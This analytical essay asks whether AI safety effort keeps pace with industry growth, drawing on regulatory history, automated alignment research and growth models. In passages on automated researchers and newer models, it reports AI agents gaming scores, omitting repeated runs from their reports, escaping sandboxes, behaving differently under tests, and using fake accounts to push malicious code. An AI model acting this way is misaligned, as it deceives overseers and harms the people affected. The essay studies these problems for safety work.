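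Special programmes for serious diseases explain much of this pattern. The share of new drugs that used one rose from 35% to 64%. The median number of patients in a trial rose from 290 to 546 for drugs outside these programmes, but only from 236 to 239 for drugs within them. The programmes may well save lives by getting good drugs to patients sooner, but they show that a strict rule can remain in force while a growing part of the industry qualifies for a faster route.

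Drug development has also become much less productive. Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They named the trend Eroom's Law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. They thought regulation was one cause, because regulators tend to tighten the rules after each drug disaster and rarely loosen them. They also blamed the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs, companies' habit of adding staff and money, and too much faith in laboratory screening. Because so many of these causes are unrelated to safety, the fall in productivity can't be used to measure safety spending.

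Changes in drug safety are harder to measure than changes in flight safety. People who take drugs are often ill already, so a death may have nothing to do with the treatment. Some harms also appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. The painkiller Vioxx passed the required trials in 1999, but its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

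### How the drug regulator came to live on fees

Until 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews, and companies complained that the reviews took too long. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees in return for committing to review deadlines. The fees allowed the FDA to increase its review staff by 60%, according to Meadows. The change came about because drug companies and patients wanted drugs to reach the market sooner, not because of a disaster.

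User fees covered 7% of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the share at 77% in 2025. Across the whole agency, fees make up $3.6 billion of the $7.1 billion budget for 2026, or 52%.

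A comparison of two of the agency's programmes shows how much the design of a fee matters. The figures, in millions of dollars, come from Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026):

| Programme and source of money | 2021 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs, fees | 1,308 | 1,813 | +39% |
| Human drugs, public money | 689 | 685 | −1% |
| Tobacco, fees | 682 | 688 | +1% |

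Fees supplied all the growth in the human drugs programme. For prescription drugs, the law sets a target for total fees and adjusts it each year for inflation and for lasting increases in the number of applications. The FDA then divides the total among companies according to their products and applications. Tobacco fees have no such adjustment, so inflation reduces what they can buy. If an AI regulator were funded like the tobacco programme, its real budget would shrink even if the AI industry did not grow.

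The workload adjustment is the closest thing in these industries to a legal rule for automatic growth, but it is small. For 2025 it added $1.5 million to a target of about $1.5 billion, while inflation added $56 million. Hiring also lagged behind funding, and by the end of that year the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer positions the adjustment created.

The arrangement has two political weaknesses. Congress must renew the prescription drug fees every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027. The trade group BIO (2026) says that, as earlier deadlines approached, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers. The industry also negotiates the agency's performance goals, and critics worry that depending on industry money could make FDA scientists less impartial. The fees initially paid only for work before approval, which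 companies wanted to speed up. Congress later let the FDA spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale, including reports of side effects.

The FDA may collect fees only if it spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews, so Congress can't simply replace taxes with fees. The minimum was $288 million for 2025, and the agency spent $399 million.

### Disasters, laws and customers

In all three industries, some of the most important changes followed disasters, often within about two years:

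| Disaster | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | Law requiring proof of safety, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Law creating a federal aviation agency, August 1958 | 26 months |
| Germany withdraws thalidomide, November 1961 | Law requiring proof of effectiveness, October 1962 | 11 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months |
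| Los Angeles collision, August 1986 | Law requiring collision-avoidance systems, December 1987 | 16 months |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Stricter certification law, December 2020 | 26 months |

The process took longer than these delays suggest. Reformers had spent more than four years on the drug bill before the Elixir deaths, and engineers had worked on collision-avoidance systems for three decades. A disaster created the political will, but reformers and engineers had already done much of the work. By the definition used here, drafting those bills was deliberate effort, even if growth in the industry made the disaster more likely.

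As an industry grows, disasters become more frequent if the risk per use stays the same. If one use in 10 million causes a fatal accident, an industry with 1 million uses a year will average one accident a decade, and one with 100 million will average ten a year. More accidents give the public more reasons to demand safety and investigators more cases to learn from, which is one way safety effort can increase as an industry grows without anyone planning it.

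But the public responds much less reliably to harm that builds up slowly. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress didn't give the FDA power over tobacco until 2009. Millions of Americans died from smoking in those 45 years, yet no single event forced Congress to act. People also choose aviation, nuclear power and drugs as examples because strict regulation eventually arrived in those industries, so these examples may give too hopeful a picture of what usually happens.

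Customers had less influence on safety spending. An airline with a reputation for crashes can lose business, but passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, electricity users can't choose which reactor supplies them, and patients in the 1930s couldn't test their medicine. Customers had more influence when they wanted something they could observe, such as a faster drug review or an aircraft that was cheaper to operate.

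### How well the comparison fits AI

Like the aviation industry, AI developers have plenty of small failures to study. More than a billion people use AI, and a company can record what its agents did and replay the situation repeatedly. It can also correct a fault in all the copies it runs within days, while airlines took years to install collision-avoidance equipment. However, AI companies have no equivalent of aviation's long-standing system of independent investigations, and they have less reason to publish a failure that a rival could use against them.

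Nuclear power is a closer match for catastrophic AI failures. A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, would expect one such accident a century. Engineers can't wait for enough accidents to learn from, so they study warning signs such as emergency shutdowns. AI developers can do the same with small deceptions or escapes from test environments, if these come before larger ones and somebody recognises them.

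AI products change much faster than aircraft or drugs. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so one fix can prevent crashes for a long time. The median drug trial in the latest period Zhang and colleagues studied took 24 weeks, while Google released three versions of its Flash model in six weeks. Aviation's rate of improvement would also be too slow for an industry that grows as fast as AI. If the risk per use fell by 7% a year, as it did for flying, but the number of uses doubled every year, total harm would rise by 86% a year.

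The older industries also had a clearer idea of what counts as failure. Everyone can agree that an aircraft has crashed, and a drug company normally has to state before a trial what result would count as success. Even so, the standard for drugs can become less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of main trials relying on a substitute measure, such as a blood test instead of survival, rose from 48% to 59%.

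AI developers must often study substitutes for the failure they most want to prevent, because it hasn't happened. They can test whether a model lies in an experiment, but they can't yet agree on how well the result predicts what a more capable model would do with real power. Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

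## Whether AI systems can supply the safety work

To do more safety work, airlines and drug regulators mainly had to employ more people. An AI company may be able to run more copies of a model instead. If AI systems can do safety research well, safety labour can grow as fast as computing power, without being limited by the shortage of experienced researchers.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that people should deliberately use frontier AI systems to help develop more capable systems safely, judge how dangerous a system is, and hold back development when necessary. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. In the other, they improve safety, which lets people safely use stronger systems to improve it further. The plan works only if the safety loop keeps up with the capability loop or helps people to slow it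 down.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued versions of this plan. OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its output. Anthropic argued in 2026 that safety research will need more automation to keep up as AI contributes more to its own development.

### Computing power as labour

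If AI systems do the research, a company's safety labour is roughly

L = σ × K × q

where K is the company's computing power for research, σ is the share of it that goes to safety, and q is the useful work that each unit of computing power buys. If K grows tenfold and σ stays the same, safety labour also grows tenfold, an elasticity of 1, without any hiring. But capability labour grows tenfold too. A company that gives safety 5% of its computing power does 19 units of capability work for each unit of safety work, however large it becomes (assuming q is the same for both). If computing power quadruples while σ falls from 4% to 1%, safety labour doesn't grow at all.

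Automated safety research is cheap by the industry's standards. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, automated researchers cost about $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments. At that price, 1% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025 would have bought nearly 1.9 million hours, about as many as 930 people work in a year. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in the world in 2025. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a good researcher's, but a company could still add more safety labour by moving a few per cent of its computing power to safety than by recruiting for years.

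A company could take AI systems off safety work as quickly as it assigned them. Laying off a safety team attracts attention, but outsiders can't see a change in how a company divides its chips. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team close to the computing power it had promised.

Automated research could also help charities that have more money than good applicants. Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers, so a university group with a computing grant can run them. But outsiders can use only the models that companies choose to sell or release.

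### Agents that did alignment research

In the April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the real research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

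Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They did better when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas.

The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on programming tasks, while the second best made programming results worse. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and found no significant improvement. That test covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that such methods fail on large models.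 However, Anthropic concedes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones.

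The second experiment, from August 2026, was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again. A separate program rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

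The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck played some part. More convincingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that a lack of human ideas isn't what limits progress on problems of this kind.

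In the test closest to a company's real work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

All ten faults were already well known and had public tests. The agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same one. Such agents could make much of product safety cheaper. The results are weaker evidence about faults too rare or too new to have tests, which are a large part of forward-looking safety research.

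### Research without a ready-made score

Choosing good experiments and coding them are different skills, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure the first separately. Each model described experiments in words and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

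Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 a run, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing power used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

Two further results matter for safety research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time to invent something new. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule from two models on four of the tasks, which made the tasks more like ordinary research, and the models' efficiency fell by about half. Four tasks are too few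 to be confident of the size of the drop.

Models did much worse when they had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to devise a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

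Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning identified this as misleading. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, ran a less structured test. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor data. When the agents found weaknesses through their own automated reviews, they added caveats instead of changing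 course. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Several of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge this possible bias. But a November test of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on Epoch's own research tasks.

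Models are also weak at judging which safety projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

Wen and colleagues think agents could partly replace judgement with volume by trying many ideas cheaply and keeping the ones that work. This is plausible when each idea can be scored reliably within hours, but trying many ideas would not help much in deciding whether a new kind of deception is worth studying.

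All these results could soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether safety or capability research gains more

The same AI agents can do both safety and capability research, so automation helps safety keep up only if it speeds up safety work about as much as capability work. Whether it does depends largely on how easily people can check the results.

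In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute expect results to be harder to check in alignment research than in capability research. A capability researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but can't safely test this directly. The researcher has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the real danger, a judgement on which experts can disagree or all be wrong.

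A simple calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose a safety project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are research and 10 are checking by people. If agents do the research 100 times as fast but people still do the checking, then

before: 90 + 10 = 100 hours

after: 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 hours

The project goes 9.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others.

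Now suppose that a capability project also takes 100 hours but needs only two hours of checking. The same agents would finish it 34 times as fast:

| Human checking, out of 100 hours | Speed-up if agents are 100 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34 times | 48 times |
| 10 hours | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 20 hours | 4.8 times | 5.0 times |

In this example, faster agents would widen the gap between capability and safety research. The last row shows the safety project if misleading reports double the time needed for checking. More computing power would barely help in that case, because the scarce input would again be experienced people. A company would have to add checkers as well as give safety a larger share of its chips.

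Checking time can be reduced, though. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. They then had another model compare the paper with the code. Measures like these could reduce the ten hours in the example to two or three.

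Some safety work is already easy to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects experiments and formal mathematics to be easier to automate than conceptual work, because people have better ways to evaluate them. He suggests doing the experimental work first, partly to learn how to supervise AI systems on the rest. Safety experiments can also be small, like the half-hour training runs in the August study, whereas capability researchers eventually need to test their ideas in very large, expensive runs.

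A commenter on the essay doubts that this will be enough. Capability researchers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and a company that makes a mistake can try again. A serious mistake about alignment might be impossible to reverse, so alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

On the present evidence, automation probably speeds up capability research more than forward-looking safety research. Product safety is in between, because agents can use existing tests for faults such as jailbreaks and flattery to check their fixes. If so, automation would push companies' safety work further towards product safety, since the same budget would produce many more results there.

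### Whether people can trust the researchers

Safety researchers study whether AI systems are trustworthy, so handing the research to AI systems seems circular. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. If one generation is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal), it could sabotage the research and approve a successor that shares its aims.

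Errors could also accumulate without any sabotage. If each safety assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the first ten will all be right only about 60% of the time. An early mistake may make later ones more likely, because a misaligned agent would then be helping with the next assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on this kind of honest failure. When developers train models on human approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested.

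Copies of one model can also make the same error, which makes their evidence look stronger than it is. If five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If their errors all come from the same false assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

Chen and colleagues defend automated research by pointing out that an objective test decided whether a method worked in their study, so nobody had to trust the agent's opinion. This answers the objection for faults that people can measure, but not for the hard judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

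Developers can also monitor the agents instead of trusting them. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to search about 1,600 transcripts from the August study and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic believes it caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

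A weaker model may be safer to use as a researcher, since it is less able to deceive people. Sonnet 5's success with the early version of Opus 4.8 suggests that this can work when the gap in ability is small. Carlsmith considers how people might get useful safety research even from models that could be scheming. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but also many ways to fail.

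The cheating researchers have seen so far seems aimed more at high scores than at sabotaging safety work, but it can still do damage. An agent that repeats a training run until it gets a good result by chance makes a useless method look effective, and a company that relies on that method may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Refusing to automate safety research also carries a risk. If companies automate capability research and leave safety to people, safety's share of all research will fall sharply, even if every safety researcher keeps their job. This is a strong reason to try automated safety research, though it isn't evidence that any particular result is correct.

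Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable on work that people can't easily judge. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that good habits carry over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can check. Both are unsolved research problems. Weak-to-strong supervision, which the April experiment studied, is an attempt at the first. A general solution would let people train agents to do the less measurable kinds of safety research, but the one idea the team tried on a commercial model gave no clear improvement.

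## Whether the growth keeps pace with the effort required

The earlier formula links safety resources (S) to industry investment (I) through the elasticity e, and a similar one can describe required effort (R):

S = a × I^e

R = b × C^k

C is the computing power that developers use to train their most capable models, and b is a constant. The exponent k is roughly the percentage rise in required effort for a 1% rise in C. Larger models need no more safety work than smaller ones if k is 0, and less if k is negative.

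Suppose investment grows by a factor of i each year and training compute by a factor of c. The ratio S/R then stays constant or rises as long as

i^e ≥ c^k

Spending on computing power is a rough measure of both AI investment and capability, since chips make up much of the industry's investment and larger training runs use more of them. With i equal to c, the condition becomes e ≥ k.

Passing this test means only that the field isn't losing ground, not that it does enough safety work.

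### Estimates of e

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing power grows fourfold a year. The table compares this with McAleese's curve for technical safety staff, the count of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences, and the tally of philanthropic giving. The last column shows the largest rise in required effort, for each tenfold rise in compute, that the resource could match:

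| Resource | Growth per year | e | Break-even rise in required effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, 2010–2025 | 21% | 0.14 | 37% |
| Conference papers, 2024–2025 | 101% | 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Philanthropic money, 2025–2026 | 221% | 0.84 | 7 times |

The estimates for papers and money each rest on a single year's change, and the 2026 figure for money is partly a projection. The alternative estimate that giving is growing by about 60% a year would lower e for money from 0.84 to 0.34. The staff curve covers 15 years, but the fourfold growth describes Anthropic only since 2023. Using McAleese's two headcounts instead gives an e of 0.17 for technical staff and 0.24 for the whole field.

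Against the slower, threefold growth of OpenAI's spending on computing power, e is 0.17 for technical staff, 0.64 for papers and 1.06 for money.

All these estimates include deliberate growth, such as Coefficient Giving's decision to hire more grantmakers, so the automatic part of each is lower.

### If every tenfold rise in compute doubles the work

Nobody seems to have measured k. As a test, suppose required effort doubles each time training compute rises tenfold, which makes k about 0.30. In the earlier safety-tax example, a developer that doubles performance must quadruple its safety compute. That gives the same k if doubling performance takes 100 times as much training compute.

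When compute grows fourfold in a year, the required effort grows by about 52% (4^0.30 ≈ 1.52). Technical staff, growing by 21% a year, would cover about a fifth less of the requirement each year, and after three years would cover only half the share they covered at the start. Philanthropic funding would grow much faster than the requirement if it grew 3.2-fold, but only slightly faster if it grew by 60%.

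However, the scarcity of researchers limits what this money can buy. If the supply elasticity is 0.5 and pay elsewhere in AI is unchanged, the number of researchers grows only about 1.5-fold. This gives an e of 0.28, slightly too low to pass the test. An elasticity of 1 gives an e of 0.42, which passes. But if pay elsewhere in AI doubles in the same year, e is only 0.23 even with an elasticity of 2. The field's budget could therefore grow fast enough to meet the requirement while its staff grows too slowly.

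### Why compute may understate the need

Required effort presumably depends on what models can do, and better training methods let developers get more from the same computing power. If methods still halve the compute needed every nine months, as they once did for image recognition, a year's progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.5. Combined with fourfold annual growth in spending, this would increase effective compute tenfold each year, and required effort would double annually instead of growing by 52%.

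AI systems may also be speeding up this progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. If training methods improved 1.9 times as fast as in the image-recognition example, the effort required would grow about 2.6-fold a year. The number of papers would then fall behind too, and only the highest estimate for money would still keep pace.

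The formula also assumes that required effort rises smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. In that case, several generations of models might need little extra safety work before one needed far more. An estimate of k based on the earlier generations would then be misleading.

### How long money takes to produce results

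Suppose a grant takes two years to produce useful safety work, because someone first has to find and train people. If the safety work needed grows 52% a year, models two years from now will need 2.3 times as much as today's, so funders must now spend 2.3 times what today's models need. As in the earlier example of late warnings, a constant delay lowers the ratio S/R but not its growth rate, so the condition is still e ≥ k.

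The delay matters more if funding rises in a single burst. In the next table, funding is flat until 2025, when it exactly covers required effort. It then grows 3.2-fold in 2026 and by 21% a year after that:

| Year | Required effort | Safety work, if money acts at once | Safety work, if money takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
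| 2028 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 2029 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 2030 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

The burst of money provides enough safety work until 2029 if there is no delay. With a two-year delay, it nearly closes the gap in 2028 but never closes it.

More money can't always shorten the delay. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, compared some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. If a project needs four six-month experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes two years whatever the budget. In that time, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 16. Ord was less certain about this effect than about his other points, and noted that examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. But two years is a long time in AI. For example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight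 model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

Ord's broader argument was mostly for doing direct research later. People can't see distant problems clearly, so those who start too early may study the wrong danger or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting people or finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more of those activities over the following decade and more direct research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument now gives much less reason to postpone research on existing models, though it still applies to problems that depend on designs nobody has built.

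Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on a similar choice. He compared extra work to prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with extra work for AI arriving in the five decades after that. He used median guesses from small groups of colleagues:

- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early scenario.
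- The late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work already done on a problem attracts more work. Under this assumption, adding 1% to the total today keeps the total 1% higher in every later year. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and his colleagues' median guess was that the late scenario had received three times as much. The ratio of early to late value becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable.

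The two versions correspond to different causes of growth in safety resources. If safety researchers recruit and inspire most of their successors, an extra researcher today leads to several more later. But if most newcomers arrive because the AI industry is booming, that researcher adds little beyond their own work. The dedicated safety field seems closer to the first case, and the wider growth in conference papers closer to the second.

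The guesses about timing also look dated. If both scenarios are now equally likely and the other guesses stay the same, extra work on the early scenario is worth 15 times as much in the first version and three times as much in the second.

### Whether newer models need more safety work

Some recent evidence suggests that more capable models can be easier to keep within set limits. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and puts something useful outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug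 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, gives separate figures for reaching outside the sandbox and for using what is there without good justification. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but unjustified use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newer models.

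Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. These instructions reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. They take little work to write, and a larger model doesn't obviously need longer ones, so k could be close to zero for this kind of fault.

But a lower rate of misbehaviour shows that safety work has improved relative to the difficulty of the problem, not that the required effort has fallen. This is closer to a rise in S/R. If Anthropic put ten times as much effort into teaching Mythos 5.2 to respect boundaries, the improvement would be compatible with a high k. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, although it thinks training on boundaries may have helped.

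The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Stronger safeguards benefit the public, but they also mean that testers must work much longer to find the remaining weaknesses.

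Models may also behave better because they recognise tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 90% of scenarios. A measured rule-breaking rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the scenarios where it suspects nothing. The 90% is invented, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

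A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does, so Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour is, or even whether it makes the model look better or worse.

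The dispute matters because Mythos 5 has already done harm outside a simulation. In a test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

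The evidence on oversight suggests more clearly that the effort required is rising. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let one AI system catch another doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned about the problem in May. If monitors miss more, developers have to find other ways to get the same protection.

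Real improvements in behaviour may not reduce total risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes that model as the company's best-aligned to date but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. A better-aligned model can pose more risk if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves and people trust it with more. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is a 13-fold improvement. If the number of tasks that agents perform grew fourfold a year and the damage per failure stayed the same, growth in use would cancel that improvement in less than two years.

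So k probably differs between kinds of safety work. It may be near zero for faults that developers can provoke and measure, and well above zero for detecting faults that a model can hide. Technical staff growing at 21% a year could keep up with the first kind of work, but could keep up with the second only if k were no higher than 0.14.

### What an extra unit of safety work is worth

It might seem that extra safety work becomes more valuable when the field falls behind, but this isn't necessarily so. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is S/(S + R), which is 50% when resources equal required effort. One more unit of resources then raises the chance by

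R / (S + R)²

If S and R both start at 100, one extra unit of S adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of avoiding disaster. A year later, R has risen to 152. If people are the scarce resource and S has grown to only 121, the chance has fallen to 44%, and one extra unit adds 0.20 points. If money is what matters and S has grown to 320, the chance has risen to 68%, and one extra unit adds only 0.07 points. An extra unit loses value in both cases, but it loses far more when resources grow quickly.

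A donor therefore loses more by waiting than a student does. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule that the value of added resources is inversely proportional to the total, a donor who waited from 2025 to 2026 would need $3.2 million to do as much good as $1 million would have done in 2025. If funding kept growing that fast for another year, the donor would need more than $10 million. A student who trains for two years while the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year will still add about two-thirds as much as a similar researcher who starts today. Donors can avoid some of this loss by paying to train people who can supervise research, who are scarcer than money.

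Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concluded that donors should probably be spending more now. It counted the FTX Foundation among the important funders, and that money disappeared when FTX collapsed. If the expected Anthropic donations also failed to arrive, a dollar saved until 2028 would be worth much more than these calculations suggest, but it would still come too late to train anyone for that year's models.
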